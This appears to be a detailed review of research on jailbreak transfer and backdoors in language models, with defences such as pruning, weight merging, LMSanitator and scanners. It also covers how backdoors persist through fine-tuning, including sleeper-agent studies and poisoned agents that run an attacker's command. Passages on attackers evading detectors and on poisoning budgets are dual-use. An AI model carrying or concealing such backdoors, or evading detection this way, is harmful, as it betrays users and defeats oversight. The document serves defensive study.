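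Between about 36% and 56% of the prompts that worked on a source model still worked after fine-tuning. New searches on the fine-tuned models succeeded about as often as the original ones, so fine-tuning had not made the models much harder to attack and seems mainly to have changed which prompts work.

The fine-tuning was light, with one pass over 8,000 to 80,000 examples at Xu and colleagues' learning rate. The source models had already been safety-trained, so these results cover transfer from one chat model to another, not from a model trained only on general text.

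Prompts found on the pretrained model from which a target was fine-tuned still generally worked better than prompts from unrelated models. Tan and colleagues also designed a search that favoured prompts likely to transfer, which reached average success rates of 63% to 89% on the fine-tuned versions. The figures in the table are therefore not an upper limit on what an attacker can achieve.

The researchers could also predict which prompts would transfer. They trained a linear classifier on the source model's hidden representations and tested it on a fine-tuned version not used to train it. For Llama 2 7B, its accuracy was about 75% from roughly the 15th layer onwards. They conclude that fine-tuning preserves the structure that transfer depends on. The classifier might also be detecting how far a prompt pushes the model past the point of refusal.

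### Do similar representations predict transfer?

*Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) compared 20 open models from three families, using 10,329 jailbreak prompts. It measured similarity by running 10,000 ordinary instructions through each model and finding the 100 nearest neighbours of each instruction's representation. Two models are similar if their lists of neighbours mostly overlap. Like CKA, this measure doesn't change if all of a model's representations rotate together.

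The more similar two models were, the better a jailbreak's strength on one predicted its success on the other. No highly similar pair showed weak transfer, but some dissimilar pairs showed strong transfer. The relationship was tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters.

Angell and colleagues then made models more similar by training one to imitate another's answers to harmless requests. In one pair, the similarity score rose from 0.28 to 0.42, meaning the models shared about 59 of every 100 neighbours, up from about 44. Jailbreaks made for the imitator then worked better on the model it had imitated. But imitation changes a model's answers as well as its representations, so the experiment doesn't show which of the two increased the transfer.

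A proof shows why this distinction matters. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, consider a model that computes a representation $\phi(x)$ and a score $w \cdot \phi(x)$. A second model transforms the representation with an invertible matrix $Q$ and adjusts the final vector to match:

$$(Q^{\top} w) \cdot (Q^{-1}\phi(x)) = w \cdot \phi(x)$$

The two models give every input the same score, so any text that fools one also fools the other, even if their representations look very different. But an attack that adds a fixed vector $\delta$ to the representation changes the first model's score by $w \cdot \delta$ and the second's by $w \cdot Q\delta$. If $Q$ is a random rotation in 1,024 dimensions, the strongest such attack on the first model shifts the second model's score by only about 2.5% as much, on average, and is as likely to shift it in the opposite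 direction as in the same one.

Experiments on real models were broadly consistent with this. Trained prompt vectors, which act directly on a model's internal numbers, mostly failed when Gupta and colleagues moved them to another language model. Text phrases transferred much better between models that handle both text and images, although the same phrase could succeed every time on one model and never on another.

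Planted triggers and found phrases both enter the model as text, so by this argument neither depends on the representations staying unchanged. Similar representations can still help predict transfer, because models that represent inputs similarly often respond to them similarly. But Angell and colleagues found strong transfer between some models with dissimilar representations, so similarity isn't necessary.

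*AnchorRep* (2026) describes a defence that reduces transfer by pushing representations apart, using CKA to measure their similarity. It also reports signs of overfitting in jailbreak phrases for Mistral-7B. Phrases that the search optimised less successfully for one request worked better on others.

Tan and colleagues tried a defence that leaves the source model's outputs unchanged. Before fine-tuning, they reordered the model's internal units and rescaled parts of its attention layers in ways that cancelled out. On four models, their transfer-optimised prompts succeeded 18% to 31% of the time after fine-tuning, compared with 67% to 89% without the defence. They attribute the drop to the change in the model's internal representations.

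Gupta and colleagues' argument, however, implies that every prompt must work equally well on the rearranged model before fine-tuning, so the loss has to arise during training. Reordering the units should not affect training, but rescaling does, because a step of a given size changes a small weight proportionally more than a large one. Two models that initially behave identically can therefore respond differently to the same attack after fine-tuning, even on the same data. This difference may not show up in ordinary use, since Tan and colleagues found no noticeable drop in performance on the tasks for which they had trained the protected models.

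## How can a user detect or remove such a backdoor?

A user who distrusts a downloaded model can change its weights, search it for the fixed outputs that a backdoor produces, or filter odd words out of the inputs. The backdoor depends on those outputs staying the same, and changing the weights is meant to disrupt this. Searching is easier when the outputs stay the same. Filtering leaves the model unchanged and is meant to keep the trigger from reaching it.

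### Resetting and pruning

More training data or a higher learning rate can wear a backdoor away, but the user can't control what ordinary fine-tuning damages. Zhang and colleagues tested three more deliberate methods against their own backdoor in BERT:

- Resetting gives a layer near the output new random values before fine-tuning. The best choice was the pooler, a small layer that transforms the CLS vector before the classification layer reads it.
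- Pruning removes units that stay idle on clean text, then fine-tunes the model again.
- Distillation fine-tunes the model on clean data while a second model guides its attention patterns.

The table gives attack success rates, scored as before by the best trigger for each label.

| Task | Label | No defence | Resetting | Distillation | Pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Positive | 100.0% | 58.0% | 100.0% | 8.7% |
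| SST-2 | Negative | 93.0% | 7.2% | 99.7% | 12.5% |
| Toxic language | Toxic | 99.9% | 26.6% | 10.7% | 9.3% |
| Toxic language | Not toxic | 91.9% | 75.9% | 62.6% | 44.6% |
| Enron | Spam | 99.2% | 26.7% | 100.0% | 2.1% |
| Enron | Not spam | 92.5% | 1.9% | 98.6% | 2.0% |

Pruning did best and lowered clean accuracy on SST-2 only from 93.2% to 92.0%. Its one poor result, 44.6% for "not toxic", is less serious given that a weak attack on a BERT model with no backdoor scored 30.4% for the same label.

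Units that respond only to the trigger are inactive on clean text. Fine-tuning on clean text therefore changes them little, which is why some backdoors survive it, but the same inactivity lets a user identify and prune them. Distillation doesn't have this advantage because it compares attention on clean text, where the trigger never appears.

Resetting has had uneven results, which fits Du and colleagues' suspicion that it leaves the backdoor in the lower layers and may only change which label a trigger produces. Resetting also suits prompt-based fine-tuning poorly, because the layers nearest the output are the pretrained ones that score vocabulary words. Resetting them would discard what they learned in pretraining, which is what makes prompt-based fine-tuning useful.

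The pruning figures are probably better than a real user would get. Zhang and colleagues tried removing between 10% and 60% of the units and, for each dataset, chose a proportion that stopped the attack and kept clean accuracy high. A user who doesn't know the triggers can measure only clean accuracy. Pruning was also less reliable in an image network, where the attack still succeeded 82.1% of the time for one label in a waste-sorting task. Pruning also lowered that network's accuracy at telling cats from dogs by 5.1 points.

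Studies of text-generating models suggest that a unit's inactivity may not be the best guide to whether it matters. *LLM Forensics* (2026) describes models with one and eight billion weights that switch from English to French or German when a prompt contains a fixed trigger. Some internal features distinguished triggered prompts from others almost perfectly, but these features did not necessarily control the switch. Removing certain features from the residual stream, the running total that each layer adds to, suppressed it. Pruning could therefore remove units that respond to the trigger and still leave the language switch intact.

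### Mixing in clean weights

A user who has a clean model with the same architecture can combine its weights with those of the suspect model. *Fine-mixing* (2022) resets some of a backdoored BERT model's weights to their clean pretrained values, then fine-tunes the mixture on a small clean dataset. One version picks the weights to reset at random, and another by how far they differ from the pretrained values. Resetting more weights weakens the backdoor further but lowers clean accuracy.

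The mixture has the same form as the grafted models of Panigrahi and colleagues. Their result suggests that a user could discard most of an attacker's changes and lose little, but only by choosing carefully which weights to keep.

Other methods average the two models. The earlier model with two weights shows how much averaging may be needed. It scored a positive review with one trigger as $a + b$, with $a = 1$ and $b = -5$. Suppose the clean model has $a = 1$ and $b = 0$, and the user gives it a share $m$ of the mixture. The score becomes

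$$1 - 5(1 - m),$$

which is above zero only if $m$ is more than 0.8. An equal mixture scores −1.5, so the attack still works. With two triggers in the review, $m$ would have to exceed 0.9.

*Here's a Free Lunch* (2024) proposed merging models to clean backdoored ones, and *Lethe* (2025) applies this to large language models. In *Lethe*, the user trains a pretrained model on a small amount of clean data, then merges this clean model with the backdoored one. LoRA worked about as well as training all the weights, since the clean model only has to dilute the backdoor and needn't be good at the user's task.

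Merging doesn't selectively remove the backdoor, though. *Neutralizing Backdoors through Information Conflicts for Large Language Models* (2024) reports merging a model trained on clean data with one trained on poisoned data. The merged model showed the abilities of both, and the paper concludes that merging affects a backdoor much as it affects any other ability.

If an attacker planted the backdoor during pretraining, starting from the public RoBERTa, a user who has a trustworthy copy of RoBERTa can use that copy instead of mixing it with the suspect model. Mixing is worthwhile only when the suspect model offers something the clean one lacks, such as training on medical text.

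### Outweighing the backdoor in a frozen model

When the pretrained weights stay frozen, the user can train the added parts to work against the backdoor. Kim and colleagues add two terms to the loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} - \lambda_1 \sum_p \lVert W_p \rVert_2 + \lambda_2 \sum_h \lVert a_h \rVert_2$$

The first sum is over the weight matrices $W_p$ of the added parts, and because of its minus sign, making them larger lowers the loss. Luong and Chen similarly enlarged a LoRA update until it outweighed the backdoor, but here the weights are enlarged during training. The second sum penalises very high attention scores $a_h$, because triggers attract unusual amounts of attention.

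Kim and colleagues' method reduced the any-trigger success rate of Shen and colleagues' backdoor in RoBERTa-base with LoRA from 100% to 9.0% on SST-2, 2.7% on AG News and 4.9% on hate speech. Across the RoBERTa experiments, the average success rate fell by 83.6% and clean accuracy by 0.78%. A user could apply the method without knowing anything about the attack. Kim and colleagues set the strength of its two terms as high as they could without losing more than 2% of clean accuracy on validation data, and any user can measure that accuracy.

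### Searching for the planted output

Wei and colleagues designed LMSanitator, a defence that searches for the backdoor's target embedding rather than its trigger. An unknown trigger is hard to find because words are discrete, so a search can't move gradually from one to the next. LMSanitator's search exploits two regularities in backdoored models: a trigger moves the output much further than an ordinary word does, and it moves the outputs for different sentences to the same place.

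The defender needs only the model and some clean text. Wei and colleagues used 2,000 sentences from Wikipedia. The search inserts seven trainable vectors $p$ into each sentence $x$, in place of word vectors, and adjusts them to minimise

$$-\,\mathrm{MSE}\big(h(x,p),\, h(x)\big) + D\big(h(\cdot,p)\big).$$

MSE is the mean squared difference between the outputs with and without the inserted vectors, and $D$ measures how much the outputs vary between sentences. A low value means that $p$ moves every sentence's output a long way to the same point, as a trigger would. The search doesn't change the model's weights. It restarts many times from different values of $p$, with an added term that steers it away from outputs already found.

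The researchers tested LMSanitator on 960 models, half of them backdoored, with 30 restarts per model. It classified 92.8% correctly. For the backdoor by Xu and colleagues, it missed one of 120 backdoored models and wrongly flagged four of 120 clean ones. It did worst on RoBERTa-large, where it missed 11 of 30 models carrying the backdoor by Zhang and colleagues. Checking a RoBERTa-large model took about 16 minutes on one graphics card.

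With 1,000 restarts per model, the search found 239 of the 252 target vectors in another 42 backdoored models. It also found 11 of the 12 target vectors in two models that Zhang and colleagues had published. Wei and colleagues compared the search with PICCOLO, an older method that looks for the trigger itself, on 12 models. PICCOLO found no true trigger in any of them.

A user who wants to keep a backdoored model can then screen its inputs with the monitor described earlier, which compares the signs of each output with those of the vectors found. Clean inputs usually matched less than 70% of the signs, and triggered inputs usually matched more than 90%. When the monitor raises an alarm, LMSanitator deletes one word at a time, then longer stretches, until the alarm stops, and classifies the remaining text.

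When only the prompt vectors at the input were trained, screening reduced the any-trigger success rate of Xu and colleagues' attack to 1.3% or less in 23 of 24 combinations of model and task. The exception was RoBERTa-large on Enron emails, at 26.7%. Results were less consistent with prompt vectors at every layer, which change the outputs more. In all these tests, Wei and colleagues gave the monitor any target vectors that the search had missed, so a user relying on the search alone might do slightly worse.

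Training all the weights makes the monitor unreliable, because triggered outputs can then move away from the planted vectors. A user of prompt-based fine-tuning should therefore run the search on the downloaded model before training it.

Such a user could also keep a frozen copy of the downloaded model to screen inputs, and pass only the clean ones to the fine-tuned classifier. Wei and colleagues described this for prompt tuning but rejected it because every input goes through a language model twice. With RoBERTa-large, it raised the time for 1,000 inputs from 19 to 42 seconds, while the ordinary monitor raised it to 23. They did not try it with prompt-based fine-tuning, but it should work there because fine-tuning doesn't change the frozen copy's outputs.

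### Removing odd words from the input

A user can run a word filter without access to the model's weights. Xu and colleagues tested a simplified version of a filter called ONION, which uses GPT-2 to measure a text's perplexity (how poorly a language model predicts it). The filter deletes any word whose removal lowers the perplexity.

The filter worked much better against phrases found in an unmodified model than against planted triggers. With the filter in place, the found phrases succeeded less than 20% of the time on both hate speech and SST, while the planted backdoor still succeeded 87.9% and 79.7% of the time, respectively. Accuracy on clean inputs dropped by 5.0 points on hate speech and 2.5 on SST because the filter also deleted ordinary words.

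The any-trigger rule makes the filter look weaker against planted triggers than it is. The six triggers' target embeddings form three opposite pairs, so in a two-class task about three of the triggers can change any given correct prediction. If the filter missed each of those three independently 41% of the time, at least one would get through on 79% of inputs. The filter may therefore have caught more than half of the individual triggers on SST, but an attacker who can make several attempts could still get one through.

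How well the filter works depends heavily on the kind of text. When Mei and colleagues ran ONION against NOTABLE with a single trigger, the attack's lowest success rate across the filter's settings was 29.7% on SST-2, 91.5% on toxic tweets and 100% on IMDB. They explain that one odd word hardly changes the perplexity of a long review, and that tweets already contain many odd words. Kim and colleagues' results fit this. With LoRA and Shen and colleagues' backdoor, ONION left an attack success rate of 12.9% on AG News but 60.3% on hate speech, where it also lowered clean accuracy from 90.3% to 77.7%.

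Other filters examine the classifier's predictions instead of the words. RAP perturbs the text and rejects inputs whose predicted probabilities hardly change, while PSIM rejects inputs on which the classifier is unusually confident. RAP failed in most of Kim and colleagues' tests, and PSIM's results ranged from complete success to complete failure. The researchers attribute this to the backdoor's target, since a backdoor aimed at one label makes the classifier especially confident in that label, but one aimed at a vector does not.

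### Scanning models before use

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) points out that the malware scans download sites already run look for harmful code in a model's files. They would miss a backdoor in the weights, which contains no such code. Zhang and colleagues suggested that trusted publishers digitally sign their models. A signature would expose an altered copy on a mirror site, but not a backdoor planted by the publisher.

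The newest scanners are mostly for text-generating models. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) presents one that relies on such models' tendency to memorise the examples used to implant a backdoor. The scanner prompts a model with only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message and collects 510 outputs under different sampling settings. It looks for strings that recur in these outputs and scores each as a possible trigger. A trigger should make the model's output more predictable and different from normal, and attention from the rest of the prompt to the trigger should be low. The scanner then tests the ten best candidates on the model.

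The method detected 36 of 41 models trained to repeat a fixed sentence when triggered, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. In the five models it missed, it either failed to isolate the trigger from the outputs or did not rank it among the ten best candidates. On 12 backdoored versions of Llama-3.1-8B, it detected 83%, compared with 77% for BAIT and 42% for ICLScan, two earlier methods.

The scanner didn't need the exact trigger. In the smallest model, one of the trigger's five tokens was enough to set off the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) likewise reports that words other than the original trigger could make backdoored models give harmful answers. This tolerance helps a scanner, but it also means blocking one known trigger doesn't make a model safe.

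Memorisation may help less when the trigger is a topic or manner rather than a fixed string. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model whose backdoor responds to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 freely sampled outputs was related to it. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to use a model's internal activity to identify triggers defined by meaning, such as a statement that the year is 2028. They assumed the investigator already knew what the backdoor did. Their methods succeeded on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

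*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* describes a different kind of scanner, which ranks every token in the vocabulary using a statistic computed from the weights, without running the model. For all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models, the top-ranked token was part of the trigger.

None of these tests covers the backdoor that Xu and colleagues planted. RoBERTa doesn't generate text, so Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner can't sample from it in the same way. The attacker trains the model to map each trigger to a vector, so there is no target sentence for the model to memorise. The most direct evidence on this kind of backdoor comes from LMSanitator.

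### Attackers who know the defence

Wei and colleagues tested LMSanitator against four attempts to evade it. The most effective one trained the model to scatter its outputs for the same trigger instead of clustering them at one point. The table shows the results for Xu and colleagues' backdoor in RoBERTa-base as the training pushed harder for scattered outputs. Wei and colleagues measured success on AG News with prompt vectors trained at every layer.

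| Pressure to scatter | Clean accuracy | Any trigger succeeds | Trigger gives its usual label | Models detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 88% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Higher | 87% | 99% | 91% | 93% |
| Higher still | 87% | 86% | 52% | 63% |
| High | 85% | 32% | 14% | 0% |
| Highest | 82% | 17% | 9% | 0% |

An attacker could avoid detection entirely only by making the backdoor much less effective. The backdoor works on unknown tasks because its output does not depend on the surrounding text, and the search relies on the same property to find it. However, an attacker could keep the backdoor fairly effective and still have a good chance of escaping detection. With the design by Shen and colleagues, one setting had a 78% any-trigger success rate and escaped detection half the time.

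An attacker who kept triggered outputs close to ordinary ones faced a similar trade-off. Planting only one or two triggers reduced detection to 77–93% in RoBERTa-large, but detection stayed at 90% or more in the other three models. Using common words as triggers did not help the attacker.

Kim and colleagues also report that their defence withstood attacks adapted to it. The scanner that reads triggers from weights fared worse against an attacker whose training penalised the statistic the scanner uses. The trigger still ranked first in some part of each of the eight models tested, but it no longer came first in the overall ranking. Bullwinkel and colleagues discuss an attacker who trains the model to respond only to the exact trigger, but they did not test this attack.

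Zhang and colleagues tested resetting, pruning and distillation only on a backdoor that was not designed to resist them. The word filter has a more obvious weakness because it looks for out-of-place words, so it would be unlikely to delete ordinary ones such as "the", which Shen and colleagues had already used to trigger working backdoors. Xu and colleagues tested the filter only on rare planted tokens and on odd-looking phrases that were found rather than planted.

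## Does the reasoning hold for large generative language models?

The reasoning only partly holds. Fine-tuning a generative model keeps the pretrained output layer, as prompt-based fine-tuning does, yet it often removes most of a planted backdoor. Some backdoors survive every later stage of training, but the studies that report this mostly measured the models' outputs, not how much their representations changed.

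### The same output layer, but many predictions

A generative model such as Llama or Qwen writes its answer one token at a time. It computes a vector $h_t$ at the last position of the text so far and scores every entry in its vocabulary:

$$p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) = \mathrm{softmax}(W h_t)_{y_t}$$

Here $x$ is the user's message, $y_{<t}$ is the part of the answer already written, and $W$ contains the vocabulary vectors from pretraining. The vector $h_t$ functions like the mask embedding in a prompt-based classifier. If a user fine-tunes the model to write "positive" or "negative" after a film review, training adds no new layer, and the formatting around the review serves as a template. Xu and colleagues' argument implies that a backdoor should survive this fine-tuning.

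The prompt-based classifier described earlier, however, compares only the label words, whereas a generative model's loss covers the whole vocabulary. Each training example therefore makes the correct token more probable and all others less probable, including the ones an attacker wants.

A generated answer also has one vector per token, so there is no single mask embedding for an attacker to control or a researcher to compare. Suppose the planted response is an exact command of 20 tokens. If the model gives each token a probability of 0.99 when the previous ones are correct, it writes the whole command 82% of the time, but at 0.90 per token it does so only 12% of the time. A modest change at each position can therefore make a long exact response unlikely. A loosely defined response, such as any kind of gibberish, should be less fragile.

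The later training is also longer and more varied. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, give the example of Composer 2, a coding model from Cursor. It started as Kimi K2.5, a model from another developer, and then went through continued pretraining, a short phase of supervised fine-tuning and large-scale reinforcement learning. Many chat models also go through direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour the better of two answers. Prompt-based fine-tuning has no counterpart to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its own outputs instead of from correct answers.

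### Backdoored models in safety training

*Sleeper Agents*, by Hubinger and colleagues (2024), was an influential early test. According to *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, by Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), Hubinger's team fine-tuned two kinds of backdoor into a model from Anthropic's Claude family. Both persisted through standard safety training, particularly in larger models and in models that reasoned in hidden text before answering. Supervised fine-tuning worked best against them, especially in smaller models.

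The researchers in that experiment began by planting a backdoor after pretraining, using a large amount of malicious data. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) point out in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* that an outside attacker may not have such access. They studied an attacker who can only add text to the web pages that a developer collects for pretraining.

### Poisoned pretraining data

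Zhang and Rando's team trained models with 0.6 to 7 billion weights from scratch on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of which they had poisoned. They then applied supervised fine-tuning and DPO to make the models helpful and safe. Each model carried one of four planted effects:

- A trigger made it write gibberish.
- A trigger made it repeat its prompt, which might contain private information.
- A trigger made it comply with harmful requests.
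- Without any trigger, it favoured certain products or false facts.

All the attacks except the third survived the later training. The fourth has no trigger, so it isn't a backdoor, which means two of the three backdoors survived. The gibberish backdoor worked on up to 100% of prompts, and it still had a clear effect when only 0.001% of the pretraining data was poisoned.

The third backdoor did not make the models measurably less safe than unpoisoned ones. The trigger still changed their answers drastically, often into incoherent text, but no longer in the way the attacker wanted. Zhang, Rando and colleagues suggest that their models may have been too weak to give coherent answers to harmful requests.

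These results do not show how much of each effect the later training removed. The researchers gave no success rates for models that had not yet learned to chat, because most of the attacks were designed for conversations, which a model handles poorly at that stage. They called an effect persistent if the final model differed measurably from an unpoisoned one.

Souly and colleagues trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters to find out how many poisoned documents an attacker needs. They gave the larger models proportionally more text. In models of every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to create a backdoor that makes the model output gibberish, but 100 were not. In the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. Adding clean text does not seem to weaken a backdoor much when the poisoned documents are spread throughout it.

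A backdoor can fade, however, when clean training continues *after* the last poisoned example, because nothing then reinforces it. The researchers gave Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights, a backdoor trigger that switched its output from English to German. The trigger's success rate was almost 100% at first and declined slowly during at least 1,700 further steps of clean pretraining. How quickly it declined depended on how they had mixed the poisoned data, even though the backdoors were equally effective at first.

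Supervised fine-tuning could remove a backdoor almost completely. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests when the prompt contained a trigger, then fine-tuned it on harmless instructions only. After 100,000 of these, the attack's success rate was close to zero, regardless of how many poisoned examples they had used.

Training that contradicted the planted response weakened the backdoor with far fewer examples. For the English-to-German backdoor, the researchers simulated safety training by teaching the models to answer German questions in English. About 2,000 such examples brought the success rate in Pythia to almost zero. In GPT-3.5-turbo, where they had planted the backdoor by fine-tuning, 100 examples brought it below 30%. The examples did not need to contain the trigger. The comparison with the 100,000 harmless instructions is rough, because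 the models and backdoors differ, but it suggests that fine-tuning can weaken a backdoor by acting on its response as well as on its trigger.

Souly and colleagues did not test realistic safety training, and they call earlier findings on persistence inconclusive. Some later descriptions of their work are wrong on this point. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) cites their work as showing that planted behaviour survives supervised fine-tuning and DPO, but Souly and colleagues found the opposite when they simulated safety training.

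### From poisoned text to a working agent

Hu's team ran the most complete test so far of poisoned pretraining data. They trained Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned. They then used supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning on clean data to turn each model into an agent that operates a computer by typing commands. The planted response was a command that would download and run an attacker's program.

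The results depended heavily on the trigger type and the style of the poisoned text. In the largest model, the most successful combination had a success rate of 92.0% after supervised fine-tuning, 91.3% after DPO and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. For the other three combinations, the final rates were 10.5%, 3.2% and zero. On ordinary inputs, the poisoned models almost never wrote the command.

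These rates count a test prompt as a success if at least one of 32 answers contained the command. The researchers argue that an agent in use would meet the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. But the rule is generous. If each answer had an independent 8% chance of containing the command, the rate would be about 93%. The chance that a single answer contains the command could therefore have changed even though these rates stayed nearly constant.

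The backdoor's success was low straight after pretraining and rose during supervised fine-tuning. Hu and colleagues explain that the pretrained model could not respond properly to users' instructions because it had not yet learned their format. Fine-tuning taught it the format, so in this case the backdoor needed the model's behaviour to change before it could work.

The backdoor survived much less often with fewer poisoned documents. A 4-billion-parameter model trained with 2,500 of them wrote the command for only 1.4% of prompts at the end of training, even with 32 attempts per prompt. Souly and colleagues had planted a gibberish backdoor with 250 documents, a tenth as many. The 1.4% figure comes from a single training run, but it suggests that 250 documents may not be enough to plant every behaviour and make it last.

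### Clean fine-tuning of a backdoored model

Zhan and colleagues assume that the attacker supplies a finished model, as in the original attack on prompt-based classifiers. They planted a backdoor that made three Qwen coding models leak login details when a trigger appeared in the code the models were working on. They then trained the models as an unsuspecting developer would, with 3,000 supervised updates on solved programming tasks and 150 steps of reinforcement learning. They measured the attack's success on 100 triggered inputs, with one attempt each.

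| Model | As supplied | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion weights | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7 billion weights | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30 billion weights | 100% | 7% | 8% |

Supervised fine-tuning removed most of the backdoor's effect, but no model lost it entirely. Even 7% could matter for an agent that handles login details all day. In the largest model, though, planting the backdoor reduced the number of test problems solved from 101 of 300 to 20, a drop that a developer would probably notice.

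The tasks were also hard for these models. Before the developer's training, the backdoored models solved fewer than 7% of the test problems. The kernel theory therefore gave no reason to expect small changes.

Cui, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, tested a case much closer to prompt-based fine-tuning. They used small generative models that classified SST-2 film reviews by answering "positive" or "negative" in text. They planted a backdoor that made a model refuse to answer when the trigger appeared, using either poisoned training data or direct edits to selected weights, and then fine-tuned the models on clean SST-2 data.

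| Model | Poisoned data, before | Poisoned data, after | Edited weights, before | Edited weights, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 100% | 70% | 69% | 48% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 87% | 4% | 49% | 53% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 46% | 0% | 53% | 54% |

The backdoor from poisoned data almost disappeared in two of the three models, although the conditions seemed ideal for its survival. The models kept their output layer and already knew the task. The backdoored Qwen2.5-1.5B classified 95.0% of clean sentences correctly before fine-tuning and 95.1% after it. A task that a model has nearly mastered therefore doesn't guarantee that a backdoor will last. (The 46% starting rate suggests that this backdoor was weak to begin with, but the one in Llama was not.)

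The kind of response the trigger produces may be part of the reason. In a prompt-based classifier, the trigger produces a label word, which fine-tuning keeps in use. Here it produced a refusal, and training on "positive" and "negative" makes every other reply less likely. Cui and colleagues did not test this explanation.

The backdoors made by editing weights worked less often at the start, but two of the three did not weaken. Further training on mathematics and programming, with some SST-2 data mixed in, left all three with success rates of 51% to 55%. However, the handwritten backdoor in the traffic-sign classifier showed that direct editing doesn't always make a backdoor durable.

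### Why supervised training does more damage

Zhan and colleagues explain the erosion with a formula much like the one for triggered inputs in the kernel theory. Let $\mathcal{L}_{\text{bd}}$ be the model's loss on the planted response to triggered inputs, so that a low value means a strong backdoor. If $G_{\text{bd}}$ is its gradient and $G_{\text{cl}}$ is the gradient of the developer's clean loss, one training step with learning rate $\eta$ gives

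$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{bd}}(\theta - \eta\, G_{\text{cl}}) \approx \mathcal{L}_{\text{bd}}(\theta) - \eta\, G_{\text{bd}} \cdot G_{\text{cl}}.$$

An update's effect on the backdoor loss depends more on its direction than on its size. For example, a model might have two weights, a backdoor gradient of (1, 0) and a learning rate of 0.1. A clean gradient of (0, 10) then moves the weights by 1 and leaves the backdoor loss unchanged, while a clean gradient of (−1, 0) moves them by only 0.1 but raises the backdoor loss by 0.1.

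The backdoor's initial strength also matters. When the researchers compared versions of the 7-billion-weight model with a similar $G_{\text{bd}} \cdot G_{\text{cl}}$ relative to the length of $G_{\text{bd}}$, the weakest backdoors kept a success rate of 23% after supervised fine-tuning and the strongest kept up to 95%. This may explain some of the disagreement between studies, since each team plants its own backdoor and an initial success rate near 100% doesn't show how strong the backdoor is. The same experiments show that a determined attacker can achieve success rates much higher than the 7% to 20% in the table.

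The formula describes one small step, and Zhan and colleagues warn that it does not predict a whole training run. A result from Cui and colleagues illustrates the problem. For the backdoor that fell from 100% to 70%, the clean and backdoor gradients had a cosine similarity of 0.20. By the formula, a positive value should have strengthened the backdoor slightly, not weakened it. (They computed the gradients with respect to the last layer's outputs, not the weights, so the test is indirect.)

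Reinforcement learning seems to have little effect on backdoors. In the table above, it changed each success rate by at most one test input in 100. When the trigger came early in the agent's work, the success rate in the largest model rose from 6% to 12%, but Zhan's team could not explain the rise and do not know whether it would happen again. *Kerkoporta* (2026) reports that a short phase of reinforcement learning restored performance that coding agents had lost when the backdoor was planted, while attack success stayed essentially unchanged.

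One possible reason is that a model in reinforcement learning trains on its own outputs, to which it already assigns fairly high probability. Supervised fine-tuning trains it to imitate text that someone else wrote, which usually produces larger errors. This would fit the contrast that Nguyen and colleagues found between the two kinds of training. But the comparison by Zhan and colleagues is uneven, because the supervised phase had 20 times as many updates, and whatever remained of the backdoor after that phase may have been the hardest part to remove.

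It is also unclear whether backdoors last longer in larger models. In the experiments by Hu and colleagues, the most successful trigger's final success rate rose from 13.1% in the smallest model to 51.9% and 92.7% in the larger ones. But the coding models in the table show no such trend, and in the SST-2 experiments the backdoor from poisoned data survived best in the smallest model.

### Backdoors that fine-tuning activates

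Some attacks depend on fine-tuning to change the model. *Watch your steps* (2025), which studies language models, and *Poison-then-Hide* (Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues, 2026), which studies image models, describe planted behaviour that stays dormant until a user's fine-tuning on clean data activates it. The attacker needs the change to be predictable, but it does not have to be small. These attacks can fail, and Jin and colleagues found that earlier versions often did when the user trained the whole model.

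### Did anyone measure the representations?

Almost all the evidence on persistence in generative models concerns behaviour. Zhang and Rando's team, Souly's team and Hu's team all scored the models' text output. Zhan and colleagues also measured losses and gradients, but not how far the representations of triggered inputs moved. As with the prompt-based classifiers, success rates alone can't show whether the representations were stable.

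Other researchers have looked inside backdoored generative models but have not compared them before and after fine-tuning. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) studied three models from the *Gaperon* (2025) family, with 1, 8 and 24 billion weights. The models' developers had planted harmless triggers during pretraining that switch the output from English to French or German.

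Lasnier's team ran each model on a text with a fake trigger and replaced the activations of one component at a time with those from runs with the real trigger. If this made the first word of the French or German continuation more probable, the component carried information about the trigger. The models detected the trigger early, within the first 7.5% to 25% of their layers. The signal then passed through attention heads, which let each token use information from others. Many of these heads also help determine the output language in ordinary text. Three to six of the ten most important heads for the trigger were also among the ten most important for the language, while chance would usually produce no overlap.

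This suggests why a backdoor might only partly survive fine-tuning. Fine-tuning usually changes the early layers least, so a model may still recognise a trigger after the later steps that produce the response have changed. That would fit the poisoned models that no longer complied with harmful requests but still wrote incoherent text when the trigger was present. The shared heads make the outcome harder to predict. Ordinary training may preserve them because the model's normal performance depends on them, or it may alter them and disturb the backdoor.

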